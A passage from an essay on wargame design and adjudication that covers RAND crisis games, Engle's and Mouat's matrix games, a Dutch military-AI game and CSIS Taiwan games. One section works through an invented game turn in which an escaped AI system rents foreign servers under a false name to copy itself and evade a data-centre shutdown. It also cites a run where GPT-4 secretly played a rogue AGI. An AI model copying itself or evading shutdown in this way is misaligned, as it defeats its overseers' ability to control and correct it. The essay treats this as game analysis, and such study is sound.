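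Jones adds that an organiser could simplify a game further by using a single team, with control playing everyone else, or by asking for a single move. He recommends combining the two when the problem is narrow enough for a one-step solution. Control then has very little to adjudicate, because no opposing team has made a move that could spoil the plan and there is no second turn in which the players would face the consequences. Such a game is close to what is now called a seminar game.

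The shorter format can reveal gaps in a plan or let officials from different departments hear each other's assumptions, but it is a poor test of whether the plan would work. In the month-long game, the European players could let an American proposal fail over several weeks of argument, whereas a single-move seminar might end with everyone agreeing that it was sensible.

### What one game can prove

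In 1964, the year of SIGMA I-64, Robert Levine, Schelling and Jones argued about crisis games in drafts they sent around RAND by internal mail. RAND later published the exchange as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991). The blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (A Horse of Peas, 2007) gives the background, and a companion post on the same blog quotes the main arguments.

Levine thought that playing a scenario would make it feel more probable than unplayed ones. He also complained that games combined "ersatz history" with "ersatz people", because the scenario departed from real events and the players differed from the leaders they represented. He worried most that policymakers would treat a result as evidence when it had no value as evidence. If a report contained a sentence that looked like a policy conclusion, somebody would probably read it as one.

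After the SIGMA games, for example, Ball asked the secretary of state why the government was considering air attacks on North Vietnam when a game had "demonstrated the ineffectiveness of such a tactic". Ball's doubts about the bombing were well founded, but a game with free adjudication could not demonstrate that it would fail, though it could show that a group of well-informed Americans expected it to.

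How much Ball should have learned from this depends on the control team. Suppose control is so sceptical of air power that it would rule the bombing a failure 95 per cent of the time if the bombing would really fail, and 85 per cent of the time if it would really succeed. An official who was 50 per cent confident that bombing would fail should then be only 53 per cent confident after control rules it a failure (0.95 ÷ 1.80). If control were better at telling the two cases apart, with rates of 80 and 40 per cent, his confidence should rise to 67 per cent. Playing ten games doesn't solve the problem if the umpires have the same doubts each time.

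A player in the early crisis games told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that he had learned speed often mattered more than scale. A platoon might be enough to confront the Soviets within 24 hours, but after that it would take a company. The lesson is plausible, but it presumably depended on what the other players and the umpires thought a platoon could achieve, since no Soviet soldiers took part.

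Levine was less convincing on how persuasive games are. McNamara, LeMay and Bundy easily dismissed results they disliked. Schneider and Ganz conclude that officials tend to ignore or discredit games that contradict their preferences. If so, a game is most likely to persuade too well when it supports what its sponsor already wanted to do, because then nobody has much reason to question the umpire.

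Jones defended "ersatz history" on practical grounds, arguing that a designer could combine today's newspapers with tomorrow's equipment to get a plausible crisis for a few years ahead. He said he knew of worse ways to plan military forces, such as planning to fight the last war again, though he did not claim this one was perfect. The method depends on the next crisis resembling something already in the newspapers, and many disputes do persist, including the one over Cyprus that he mentioned.

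For Schelling, a game needed at least two groups making decisions separately, with neither fully knowing the other's plans and information. Such groups can misread a signal, bluff, or miss a concession that the other side thinks is obvious. An analyst working alone cannot reproduce this, because he knows what both sides mean. Schelling compared him to someone who has hidden a face in a picture and can no longer judge how hard it is to find. This defence of games did not require them to predict anything.

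He also wrote in a 1987 essay, quoted in Conversable Economist (2020), that nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him".

Levine's objection to single games does not apply to Schelling's argument. If a player in one run thinks of a move that the analysts had missed, the analysts will still know about it even if nobody makes that move in a second run. They still have to find out by other means whether it would work. Schelling's argument works better for games with separate teams than for the one-team seminar, which can collect ideas from several people but cannot produce a misunderstanding between two sides.

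His claim is hard to test, though, because organisers would need a record of what the analysts had thought of before the game. SIGMA's main warning would probably fail such a test because, according to the Los Angeles Times, Robert Johnson's committee had doubted from the start that bombing would work, and its game strengthened that doubt. The hotline between Washington and Moscow is a more promising example. RAND's *A focus on gaming for research*, a brochure about its own services, traces the idea to a RAND game in 1961. It is the kind of idea Schelling had in mind, but a brochure is weak evidence that nobody had thought of it earlier.

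Later researchers tried to make political games easier to compare. In *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*, Shubik and Brewer (1971) reported the complaint that free games are unscientific because nobody can replicate them, but noted that rigid games usually prevent players from taking any option the designers left out. They proposed a one-player computer game with partly rigid rules. In *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, Niblack and Kanter (1990) designed a crisis game that organisers could record and rerun after changing key variables.

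A rerun helps with Levine's problem more than with Schelling's, because the referee still has to accept an unexpected idea. RAND's referees could reject a move as inconsistent with a country's past behaviour. This kept players from inventing absurd policies, but a referee in 1955 might also have rejected a real change in Soviet policy because it had no precedent.

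## The matrix game, and one with an escaped AI

In a matrix game, the players at least argue about a move without precedent before anyone sets its odds. Chris Engle, an American psychiatric social worker and hobby wargamer, invented the method in 1988. According to Hayes (1999), in *Matrix gaming newsletter*, he wanted a player to be able to play an entire country, and he tried a system based on words after being told that only one based on numbers would work.

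### Engle's words

Engle published his first ideas in May 1988 in The Nugget, the journal of the British group Wargame Developments. The blog Wargaming Miscellany (2016), whose author ran some of the first matrix games in Britain, quotes a second article, from that July. In it, two players argue for opposing interpretations of how an event would turn out. If they can't agree quickly, the referee decides.

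In the early games, players built their arguments from a list of words printed on "cue cards". For a pirate game that Engle ran for children aged nine to thirteen, he sorted the cards under headings such as Motivations, Emotions and Fencing, with words such as "lunge", "wound" and "anger". By 1991 there was a standard pack of 54. Balagan's *Engle Matrix Game as a Wargaming Campaign* has a later list of 26 entries, ranging from "ambush" and "supply lines" to "shame" and "love". In one of its examples, a general wants to strengthen a city's defences. His action comes under "terrain" and his result under "tactical advantage". One of his reasons is "love", because the population supports him, and another is "fear", because the enemy may attack at any moment.

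The word list turned out to be unnecessary. At a conference in 1991, Wargaming Miscellany's author and a colleague ran a game about the Peninsular War twice with seven players, and found that the players no longer needed the cards after a couple of turns. They still needed the structure of an action, a result and three reasons. Being able to play without the list matters for unfamiliar crises, because a word list reminds players of things its designer had already thought of.

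The name "matrix game" is confusing because "matrix" also has meanings unrelated to Engle's method. In *What are Social Matrix Games*, Engle (2025) explains that each player forms a "mental matrix" of the situation, with one piece of information in each cell, and that no two players' matrices are the same. UNAM's *Matrix Games* describes the game theory version, in which two players each choose a move and a payoff table fixes in advance who wins and how much for every pair of moves. "Matrix" can also mean a table of players' resources, as it does in the paper on the AI strategy game Intelligence Rising.

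### From an argument to a roll

Professional matrix games now usually follow a procedure from Tom Mouat, who has run such games since 1988. In this procedure, described in *Practical Advice on Matrix Games* (Mouat, 2020), a player names something that happens, its measurable result, and the reasons it should succeed. The other players then give any reasons it might fail. If nobody has a good objection, the action succeeds without a roll. Mouat argues that the player chose the action as the most important thing to do that turn, so it should work unless something is wrong with it.

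If there are good reasons on both sides, players in recreational games usually roll two six-sided dice and need a total of 7 or more for success. Each strong reason in favour adds 1 to the total and each strong reason against subtracts 1. The facilitator has to keep the two sides comparable. A compelling reason might count double, two or three weak ones might together count as one, and rephrasing a reason already accepted earns nothing.

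Two of Mouat's other rules affect the order to the data centre. Players can't argue that another player agrees to something, because they can ask that player. If someone is playing the cloud provider, the government's team has to get that person's cooperation first, and the argument is only about what happens once the provider tries to comply. Players also can't rely on large assumptions. A reason has to be common sense or an "established fact", meaning something that the game's briefing mentions or an earlier argument has made true. The government can't cite a list of every server the system uses unless it has already argued successfully for getting one.

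Suppose the provider agrees. The government's action is to shut the site down, and the result it wants is for the site to be powered off within six hours. The facilitator accepts three reasons in favour: the provider's engineers are in the building, the grid operator will cut the power at the same time, and the provider rehearsed a shutdown last year. Another player objects that the backup generators will start automatically, and the facilitator accepts that too. The net score is +2, so the government needs 5 or more on the dice.

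| Net score from the arguments | Total needed on two dice | Combinations that succeed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 10 | 6 of 36 | 17% |
| −2 | 9 | 10 of 36 | 28% |
| −1 | 8 | 15 of 36 | 42% |
| 0 | 7 | 21 of 36 | 58% |
| +1 | 6 | 26 of 36 | 72% |
| +2 | 5 | 30 of 36 | 83% |
| +3 | 4 | 33 of 36 | 92% |

The arguments have therefore raised the chance of success from 58 to 83 per cent. The chance starts above 50 per cent because there are more ways to roll 7 or higher than 6 or lower, and Mouat accepts this "narrative bias" because it keeps the story moving. From a score of zero, the first accepted reason in favour adds 14 percentage points and the third only 8, while the first objection lowers the chance by 17. A player with a strong case therefore gains little by adding to it, and an opponent with one good objection should make sure the facilitator accepts it.

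The wording of the result matters at least as much. Suppose the government had said that the system would no longer be running anywhere. The same three reasons apply, but an opponent can now also object that copies may exist elsewhere. If the facilitator finds this compelling and counts it double, the net score falls to zero and the chance of success to 58 per cent. When the stated result was only that the site would go dark, other copies were a possible consequence to deal with later, not a reason for the shutdown to fail. Mouat warns facilitators to watch for players switching between objecting to an action and objecting to what might follow from it.

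### One roll or three

The umpire also has to decide how much a player can do in one action. A reader of Wargaming Miscellany who runs matrix games gives the example of a player ordering a division across half a continent in one turn. Mouat allows one action per turn and says a big project should need no more than three successful arguments, because otherwise the game becomes mostly about that project.

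Suppose the umpire treats stopping the escaped system as a big project with three steps: finding the copies, shutting down the sites, and checking that nothing survived. If the arguments on each step balance, each step has a 58 per cent chance of success. The chance that all three succeed at the first attempt is 0.583 cubed, or about 20 per cent, whereas a single roll for the whole plan would have a 58 per cent chance. To have the same chance with three rolls, the government would need a net score of +2 on every step, which would raise the chance of each to 83.3 per cent.

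Meckel's infantry attack had the same problem in 1873, but in a matrix game a step that succeeds stays done unless a later argument undoes it. Suppose the umpire lets the government retry failed steps and the game lasts six turns, the minimum Mouat recommends. The plan then succeeds if at least three of the six rolls do, and the chance of that is about 80 per cent. So even if nobody says anything about AI, the same plan with equally good arguments can have a 20, 58 or 80 per cent chance of success, depending on how the umpire divides it and whether failed steps can be retried.

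It can still make sense to divide a plan to stop an AI system, because its parts can fail separately and a single roll hides them. Separate steps also give opponents time to respond. But the umpire should then ask for the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have worked, and check whether the group would defend the combined figure. If a group thinks a three-step plan has an even chance overall, it would have to give each step about 79 per cent.

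### Cards, votes and other ways to set the odds

Mouat used to use the two-dice method routinely, but for policy and analytical games he now recommends estimated probabilities. After the arguments, everyone present silently chooses a card showing how likely they think the action is to succeed, and they all reveal their cards at once. The facilitator combines the estimates into a single chance and rolls percentage dice. Participants are supposed to step out of their roles when they make their estimates, which Mouat concedes is difficult for competitive people. He suggests players may have to sit out the vote on their own arguments.

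He bases his case for the cards on research into the wisdom of crowds. According to that research, groups estimate well when their members hold diverse opinions, judge independently and have some way of combining their judgments. The cards combine everyone's judgment of the reasons, instead of leaving a facilitator to add them up alone.

How the facilitator combines the cards can change the odds considerably. Suppose seven people judge the shutdown order and choose 10, 10, 10, 50, 70, 70 and 90 per cent. The most common estimate is 10, the middle one is 50 and the average is 44. Mouat prefers the most common or the middle value because both are quicker to find than the average. The choice hardly matters in a group that roughly agrees, but in a divided group it could mean the difference between a 10 and a 50 per cent chance of success. The split would be more interesting than any of these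 numbers, since three people apparently know or believe something the others don't.

The wording on the cards also needs care. In slides published by Professional Wargaming, Mouat notes that no adjective means a 30 per cent chance to most people. He advises facilitators to express every estimate as a chance of success, because people react differently to a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of failure.

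Some groups won't use dice. Mouat thinks they are wrong, but he knows that a facilitator can't win this argument with a sufficiently senior officer. One alternative is a show of hands in which the most senior people vote last. Another is a vote with three options: agree, disagree and not sure. A narrow majority with many people unsure suggests a weak effect that nobody cares much about. If the vote is just as close but hardly anyone is unsure, the action may succeed but provoke a backlash that an opponent can exploit in a later turn.

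A vote without dice, like any deterministic method, treats the expected result as certain, so the group never has to deal with a failure that only a minority foresaw.

In other versions, one person judges each argument. Balagan's referee rates it on a scale from "stupid", which cannot succeed, to "irrefutable", which always succeeds. A normal argument needs a roll of 4 or more on one die, and a very strong one needs 2 or more. In a version described by Engle and Hale-Evans, another player sets the number needed for the argument to succeed.

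Engle's current online version has no umpire. Any player can challenge a move, and it must survive a 50/50 roll for each challenger, so a move with three challengers has a 12.5 per cent chance of surviving. As Engle says, moves that bother lots of people are unlikely to happen. This is a reasonable way to share control of a story, but it gives the lowest odds to the most unpopular moves, even if they are feasible. An AI system's escape is likely to be very unpopular with the people playing governments.

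### An escaped system as a player

Griffin and Riggs's *Transcript of GPT-4 playing a rogue AGI in a Matrix Game* comes from a run of QuAI Sera Sera with six human players, in which OpenAI's language model GPT-4 secretly played an escaped AI system called ADA. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence.) GPT-4 was a player, which is a different job from deciding what the players' moves achieve.

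The secrecy was useful because people who don't know that a move comes from a machine can't let that fact affect how harshly they judge it or how seriously they take it. A transcript also lets readers judge the moves for themselves. But one run can't show how often a system like ADA would succeed, because different rolls could have changed the ending. A matrix game also rewards producing plausible reasons on demand, which language models are good at. A model's success in the role is therefore partly evidence of its skill in arguing with the people at the table, and a real system would also need to get past security controls that arguments can't affect.

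In an invented turn, the escaped system is running only in the data centre. Its player goes first and argues that the system rents servers abroad under a false name and has a working copy of itself there by the end of the week. The player gives two reasons: an earlier action established that the system has money, and companies rent servers to strangers every day. The provider's player objects that somebody would notice so much data leaving the site. Two reasons for and one against give a net score of +1, so the action succeeds on a roll of 6 or more. The roll is 8, so the system now has a copy running abroad.

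The government then makes its earlier shutdown argument, needs 5 and rolls 5, so the site shuts down. An intelligence agency tries to find the copy abroad. It can trace the payment, but other players object that the name was false and that the foreign authorities have no reason to hurry. It needs 8, rolls 6 and fails. The objections explain the failure, which Mouat considers a major benefit of collecting them. The agency now knows that it should probably try to get the foreign authorities to cooperate next.

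The order of play decided much of this. The system's player went first, and the copy had a 72 per cent chance of getting out. If the government had gone first, its shutdown order would have succeeded 83 per cent of the time. The system could have tried to escape only in the remaining 17 per cent of cases, so its overall chance would have been about 12 per cent. When an earlier action ruins a player's plans, Mouat usually tells them they were unlucky, and he suggests randomising the order if it keeps happening. But this game is meant to explore whether people can react in time, which is nearly the same question as who goes first.

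The number of players matters in a similar way. Mouat describes sponsors who want a Baltic crisis game with a separate player for every country, which gives Russia one action per turn against seven from the others. An escaped system facing half a dozen human organisations would have the same disadvantage, although a system that can run many copies might in reality do more things at once than any of them. Mouat would rather merge some of the opposing roles, but he also mentions giving a powerful player two arguments per turn, or one with double effect. Whichever of these the designer chooses, they have to decide how capable the system is before the players argue about it.

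Secrecy is harder to arrange. The government's player heard the plan to hide a copy abroad, although the officials in the story would not have known about it. Mouat lets a player submit a secret argument, which the facilitator resolves when events reveal it. He restricts these to misdirection, such as a decoy that an opponent is sure to go after, because too many secret arguments slow the game and spoil its atmosphere. A decoy running in the data centre would qualify, but a copy hidden abroad fits the rule less well, even though it may be the most important fact in the game.

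### Military AI at the REAIM summit

A Dutch game about military AI combines argued odds with fixed rules and partly solves the secrecy problem. *REAIM War Game*, by de Nooijer and Stolk, describes this educational game, which they developed on behalf of the Dutch foreign and defence ministries for the summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM). Students played two fictional states, two companies, an aid organisation, a drug cartel, a group of Arctic insurgents and a gang of cyber criminals. They competed in a megacity, an Arctic region and cyberspace over three turns. Each turn represented 6 to 12 months, and the game jumped several years between turns so that the AI could improve.

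The game did use argued adjudication. After the teams had argued about an order, the facilitator set its chance of success in steps of 10 per cent, and the team that gave the order rolled a ten-sided die. Low numbers were better, except that zero was the worst roll. Side effects were better the further the roll fell below the target, and worse the further it rose above it. A zero required a second roll, with an even chance of a serious mishap, such as a fatal error by the AI. So about one order in 20 led to a serious mishap, however good the arguments for it.

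Teams could cite their AI capabilities as reasons, but each was on the hidden side of a unit's counter, and a team had to turn the counter over to use it. Teams submitted their cyberspace orders in writing, and the facilitators announced them anonymously. Teams could therefore surprise opponents with a capability or leave them unsure who had attacked, which is difficult when every player argues openly for every move.

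The designers set the odds of some outcomes by rule instead of leaving them to argument. The chance of developing a new AI capability started between 40 and 80 per cent and rose by 10 points for every faction that already had it, up to a maximum of 80. The designers had therefore built in the assumption that catching up is easier than inventing, and a student who disagreed had no way to contest it.

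In combat, the players could argue about the odds but not about the table that set the consequences. With a target of 6, a roll of 3 or less destroyed the defender, 4 put it out of action, 5 made it retreat and 6 left both sides locked in combat. Higher rolls hurt the attacker, and a 9 or a zero destroyed it. If the attacker's arguments persuaded the facilitator to raise the target to 7, this shifted every row of the table. The chance of destroying the defender rose from 30 to 40 per cent, and the attacker's own chance of destruction fell from 20 to 10.

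This mixture seems sensible for teaching. A student who has to argue that a drone swarm would help in a crowded city must think about what the swarm can do there. The facilitators, who included experts, could correct mistakes on the spot. The percentages would be poor evidence about real drone swarms, but the game did not need such evidence.

### Eloquence and evidence

The main criticism of argued odds is that a good speaker, or a belief everyone in the room shares, can take the place of evidence. A reader of the blog Wargaming Miscellany asked how players prove that their arguments rest on facts rather than hopes, and pointed out that many historical generals had also relied on analysis that led to an unlikely defeat. Its author replied that properly historical arguments tend to do better. The reader then asked whether "historical" meant the most popular version of history or the one the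 umpire supported.

The exchange was about hobby games, in which players can look things up. In a game about General Gordon and the siege of Khartoum, one player argued that the failure of an Irish Home Rule Bill had brought down the British government and that its successor had ordered a withdrawal from the Sudan. The umpire took this seriously because it was historically possible. The British players defeated the argument but used up their own arguments for the turn. Anyone who doubted the umpire's ruling could have read about British politics in the 1880s. A player who claims that an AI system could hide inside a power company's network for a month has no such history to draw on, so the group's expectations count for more.

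Mouat recognises much of the problem. He warns that a game depends on skill with language, which may disadvantage people in a multinational group, and that the loudest voices can shape the odds if a discussion goes on too long. He also advises against casting a quiet introvert as a forceful leader. Following this advice may make the leader more realistic, but it could also give forceful leaders better odds for reasons unrelated to their plans.

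The simultaneous cards are Mouat's best protection against dominant players, because nobody sees a senior officer's estimate before giving their own. But the estimates still aren't independent in the sense that research on crowds requires, because everyone has just heard the same speeches, and in a policy game they may also have read the same reports and worked in the same offices. If ten officials all believe that a large cloud provider would obey an emergency order, ten cards marked 90 per cent are little more informative than one. Mouat asks for diversity of thought for this reason, but it is hard to arrange when the sponsor chooses the participants.

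The best reply to the criticism is that a matrix game makes people state their reasons before the outcome is known, while a free umpire or the designer of a rule table can avoid doing so. ShadowBox Training's *Matrix Games* describes the argument as the main way the game teaches, because it exposes assumptions and different perspectives. The training firm has an interest in saying so. Its main example is a manufacturer whose staff handled a real crisis well a couple of months after playing. The client believed the game helped, but that is weak evidence that it did. Still, the narrower claim that people reveal their assumptions when they have to defend a plan is easy to believe and to check against a record of the game.

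A record is most useful when it ties each reason to a number. In the shutdown example, the notes would list three reasons in favour and one objection about generators. If an engineer later says that the generators could run the site for two days and that the objection deserved double weight, anyone can recalculate the result. The net score falls from +2 to +1, and the chance from 83 to 72 per cent. The cards used in the method that Mouat recommends for serious analysis record each person's estimate of the odds, but not the reasons behind it. Someone who nodded at the point about generators may have chosen 30 per cent because the government's player seemed nervous. An organiser could reduce the problem by collecting estimates before and after the arguments and asking anyone whose estimate changed to write down why. That would at least show how much of the final number came from the debate.

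Mouat and Engle disagree about what the results are good for. Mouat cites research by Green and Armstrong suggesting that role-play predicts decisions in conflicts better than experts or game theory do, and says the predictive power of such a simple game continually surprises him. Engle says matrix games simulate human imagination at best. In his view, they can suggest possibilities and help people plan for contingencies, but they "cannot describe probabilities". He thinks repeated play might reveal something about public opinion but could not predict an election.

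Engle is more convincing about the odds. The research Mouat cites is about what people in conflict decide to do, so it might support a prediction that a provider would stall when it receives an order. It doesn't help a facilitator judge whether a copy of the system survived, which depends on engineering. Mouat partly accepts this distinction, because he advises facilitators to consult experts on technical questions and to trust role-play for the reactions of groups of people. The two kinds of question are hard to separate for an escaped AI system, since what it decides to do is partly a technical question and no one has much experience predicting it.

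Practitioners have found limits to the method on related technical subjects. Mouat lists cyber conflict among the subjects that suit matrix games, and argues that the games let people discuss it without classified details. But at a US Naval War College forum, Jeremy Sepinsky of CNA, an American research organisation, described the method's limitations in adjudicating intelligence and surveillance, and in working out the effects of cyber and space operations (summarised in Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022, *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches*). A loss-of-control game would have to adjudicate both surveillance and cyber operations, because players would need to find the system and attack or isolate it through a network.

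At the same forum, Pete Pellegrino argued that people who focus on the adjudicated output instead of the players' decisions have their eye "on the wrong ball". On this view, it hardly matters whether the shutdown had a 58 or an 83 per cent chance, as long as the government's players had to think about generators and foreign copies. This is a good defence of a game with one or two turns, but in a game with six, the players' later decisions depend on which earlier actions succeeded. A team that thinks it has shut the system down may spend the rest of the game on the press conference, so the organisers will learn very little about what it would have done if the shutdown had failed.

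## Rules-based policy games run many times

Two groups playing the same matrix game can give the same action quite different odds. If their games end differently, the organiser can't tell whether the plan or the group made the difference. Fixed rules remove this problem, so it is more useful to play the same crisis many times. In *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) describe a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026, which they ran 24 times for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington.

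In most runs, Taiwan, the United States and Japan defeated the Chinese invasion but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. Public accounts of the Pentagon's classified games suggest that China does better in those games. Cancian and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including that many classified games are seminars in which a white team judges the moves, so the results depend on that team's views. They wanted rules that outsiders could inspect.

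The players commanded armed forces, not governments. According to Military Times' *In think tank's Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost*, they included retired officers, think tank experts and government officials. They gave orders to squadrons of aircraft, groups of ships and battalions of troops, and the rules determined the results. Each turn covered three and a half days, and most runs lasted about six turns, or three weeks of war. The designers chose this pace so that a game would fit into one day.

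### Where the combat tables came from

Cancian and colleagues built their tables in two ways. The "method of history" starts from past operations. For example, they used the landings at Normandy, Okinawa and the Falklands to estimate how many troops China could ship across the strait. The "method of Pks" (probabilities of kill) starts from the performance of individual weapons and combines the figures into a result for a whole engagement.

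The historical method allows for friction, such as the delays that keep a tank battalion from ever advancing at the top speed of its tanks. But the method needs a good precedent, and when Cancian and colleagues wrote their report, they knew of none for a mass attack with precision-guided ballistic missiles on defended targets. The designers had to estimate the results of such an attack from single launches and tests of interceptors.

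The choice of source can change the odds greatly. In Assassin's Mace, a wargame for training American officers, an F-35 fighter that attacks a Chinese J-20 destroys it on a roll of 7 or more on a 12-sided die, a 50 per cent chance. Cancian and colleagues point out that in most wars air forces have lost less than 1 per cent of their aircraft per sortie, and about 2 per cent in the Battle of Britain. Classified test data isn't necessarily better. US Air Force tests gave one air-to-air missile a 92 per cent hit rate before it went to Vietnam, where it hit 13 per cent of the time.

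### Ninety-six missiles and three ships

In one worked example, 24 Chinese bombers fire 96 supersonic missiles at two American destroyers and a cruiser. A missile flying five metres above the sea comes into a ship's view about 20 kilometres away, which leaves roughly 30 seconds before it hits. The designers therefore allow the ships one chance to shoot, with two interceptors for each missile.

The designers assume that 15 per cent of the missiles malfunction at launch, based on American cruise missile launches in the 1991 Gulf War. Each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of success, so 9 per cent of missiles get past two interceptors (0.3 × 0.3). Short-range defences and jamming stop 70 per cent of those, and 10 per cent of the rest miss. The designers also add a 5 per cent chance of a disastrous mistake by the attacker and another 5 per cent for the defender. They turn these probabilities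 into a table, and the umpire rolls once for each salvo of about 25 missiles.

| Roll on a 20-sided die | Chance | Result of the salvo |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 30% | No hits |
| 7–13 | 35% | 1 hit |
| 14–17 | 20% | 2 hits |
| 18–19 | 10% | 3 hits |
| 20 | 5% | The whole group is destroyed |

The four rolls in the example are 13, 3, 15 and 2, which give one, zero, two and zero hits. The designers assign the three hits at random, and each strikes a different ship. All three ships are sunk or out of action.

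Because the inputs are public, anyone can check the table against them. Multiplying the inputs gives each missile about a 2 per cent chance of hitting (0.85 × 0.09 × 0.3 × 0.9), or about half a hit per salvo. But the first four rows of the table average about one hit per salvo, about twice as many. The chance of a disastrous mistake by the defenders accounts for the last row, but not for this difference. The original table also gives the chance of two hits as 15 per cent, although it assigns that result four faces of a 20-sided die, which is 20 per cent.

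The inputs are uncertain too, even for missile attacks on ships, one of the best-documented kinds of combat in the game. Cancian and colleagues admit that a 70 per cent success rate for interceptors seems optimistic, and one of their sources gives a range of 50 to 100 per cent. At 50 per cent, a quarter of the missiles would get past both interceptors. They also cite a historical study in which 34 of 124 missiles (27 per cent) hit ships that were alert and defending themselves. Their base assumption for supersonic missiles, including the defenders' mistakes, works out at 7.4 per cent.

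### Changing one assumption at a time

The designers first set every assumption to the value they considered most likely and ran this base scenario three times. They then changed assumptions to see which ones mattered. Testing every combination of the 25 assumptions, each with two possible values, would have needed 2²⁵ scenarios, or about 33.5 million.

The clearest test involved an American air-launched missile called the JASSM-ER. The United States was expected to have thousands of them by 2026, but public documents did not establish whether they could hit moving ships. The base scenario assumed they could, to a limited extent. The assumption mattered because the Americans always used up their roughly 450 specialised anti-ship missiles within the first week. In runs 4 to 7, the designers changed only this assumption, so that the JASSM-ER could not hit ships at sea.

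Two of the three base runs ended in a clear Chinese defeat and the third in a stalemate leaning against China. With the weaker missile, Cancian and colleagues report one clear defeat and two stalemates leaning against China, although their appendix lists four of these runs. The results differ by a single game, and different players could easily have caused that difference. The course of the games is better evidence of the missile's effect, because without the stronger missile the Americans needed other, slower ways to attack the invasion fleet.

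Run 24 also made Japan neutral and closed its bases to American aircraft, and China won. Without those bases, American fighters could do little over Taiwan. The designers had been looking for conditions in which China could beat the United States, and they called this scenario "Ragnarok." The run shows how China could win, but a single run can't show how often it would win under those conditions.

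Most of the other runs changed several assumptions at once. In run 12, for example, the JASSM-ER could not hit ships, another crisis distracted the United States, and Taiwan's army was slow to react and less capable. If China does better in such a run, nobody can tell which change was responsible. These runs can still test whether the main result holds when several things go wrong together.

| Scenario | Outcomes | Average US aircraft lost | Average US ships lost | Average Chinese ships lost |
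|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 Chinese defeats, 1 stalemate leaning against China | 270 | 17 | 138 |
| Pessimistic | 3 Chinese defeats, 7 stalemates leaning against China, 2 undecided, 3 leaning towards China | 484 | 14 | 113 |
| Optimistic | Chinese defeats only | 200 | 8 | 129 |
| Taiwan fights alone (one run) | Chinese victory after 10 weeks | None | None | 34 |
| Ragnarok (one run) | Chinese victory | Not stated | 47, plus 15 submarines | Not stated |

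The published run counts don't quite agree. The appendix lists 18 pessimistic runs and one optimistic run, while the results chapter describes two optimistic runs and gives outcomes for only 15 pessimistic ones. The averages given for some losses also vary slightly from place to place. These discrepancies don't change the general pattern, but they would make the study harder to repeat exactly.

American aircraft losses varied widely around the average, from 90 to 774 in the pessimistic runs, mainly because aggressive teams rushed reinforcements to bases near Taiwan, where Chinese missiles destroyed them. In the base runs, about 90 per cent of US and partner aircraft losses happened on the ground. Better American fighters and pilots therefore made little difference, whereas spreading aircraft across civilian airports reduced losses. A designer might not have guessed these results from the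 combat tables, because they depend on where players put their aircraft.

Repetition also made the study less vulnerable to freak results. In one run, the Chinese player tried to defend China's coast and invade Taiwan at the same time, and lost the entire invasion fleet in the first turn. Someone who saw only that game might have concluded that an invasion was hopeless, but other Chinese strategies did much better.

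### Judgment at the start and the end

Umpires still used their judgment when players created a plausible situation that the rules did not cover. Most games stopped long before the war would have, so the project staff also judged who was winning, mainly by whether China held working ports and airports on Taiwan. The scorecard that ranks the importance of each assumption also reflects the authors' reading of the games, and they do not claim to have proved cause and effect.

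The designers made the largest judgments before play, when they decided that China would invade, that Taiwan would resist and that the United States would fight in all but one run. They considered letting experts discuss political decisions during the game, or rolling a die for them, but fixed them in advance to control the comparison. They left out nuclear decisions by the players, and surrender by Taiwan, which they thought nobody could usefully wargame. Readers can therefore learn a lot from the game about what would happen to the invasion fleet if Taiwan fought on, but nothing about whether Taiwan would do so.

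A blockade makes these political decisions harder to set aside. *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) reports on 26 later CSIS games about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan in 2028. According to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025), each scenario simulated 20 weeks, far longer than the invasion game. The researchers combined different levels of Chinese force with other conditions, such as better-protected Taiwanese infrastructure, more cargo ships for convoys and deadlier Chinese missiles. They conceded that some combinations were uninteresting because one side was so much stronger.

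The versions ranged in severity from the Chinese coast guard stopping and searching ships to missiles hitting American and Japanese bases. Taiwan could accept the blockade or try to break it by force, according to Overt Defense's *What If China Blockaded of Taiwan?* (2025). Other conditions included whether Japan would help defend Taiwan and whether the fighting would spread beyond the blockade zone.

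Combat tables can give the number of cargo ships that reach port after a convoy battle, but someone has to judge when Beijing would stop boarding ships and start sinking them, and whether Tokyo would then join in. Either a designer fixes the level of force in advance or a player chooses it during the game. CSIS concludes that any blockade would create pressure to escalate that would be hard to contain. This conclusion is plausible, but it depends much more on beliefs about political leaders than the figures for sunken ships do.

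### Using rules to study the players

Some researchers use fixed rules to study how people make such decisions. Cancian and colleagues cite a series of games by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, who varied whether an enemy had shot down a drone or a manned aircraft, and what happened to the pilot. He recorded how the players discussed their response because he wanted to learn whether losing a drone creates a different risk of escalation. The players' decisions were therefore the results of the games.

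SIGNAL, developed by Andrew Reddie, Bethany Goldblum and colleagues, applies the same idea to nuclear escalation. It is an online game in which three players run invented countries under fixed rules. The researchers can give groups different sets of nuclear weapons and compare what they do. Because a computer applies the rules, the game needs no umpire and can collect decisions from many more players than a game played around a map, as at CSIS.

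If the CSIS missile table is wrong, the estimate of ships sunk is wrong too. In an experiment, both groups face the same errors, so a difference between them can still be informative, but the rules can also create that difference. If a game understates the drawbacks or risks of using small nuclear weapons, players who have them will probably use them more often, and adding thousands of players won't correct that bias.

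### What the rules leave out

Critics of rules-based games usually object that the designers' assumptions shape every run and that the rules exclude moves nobody foresaw. In the CSIS invasion game, players often proposed imaginative uses of cyberattacks, special forces and new weapons, but the designers allowed only capabilities that a country had already demonstrated or had concrete plans to field. An American cyberattack could cut the power at some Chinese ports and reduce their shipping capacity by 20 per cent for a turn, but it could not black out eastern China, however good the player's argument.

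This was a reasonable way to stop players from inventing a miracle weapon, but it also kept the game from revealing a successful surprise of that kind. In a matrix game, the player could at least have argued for one.

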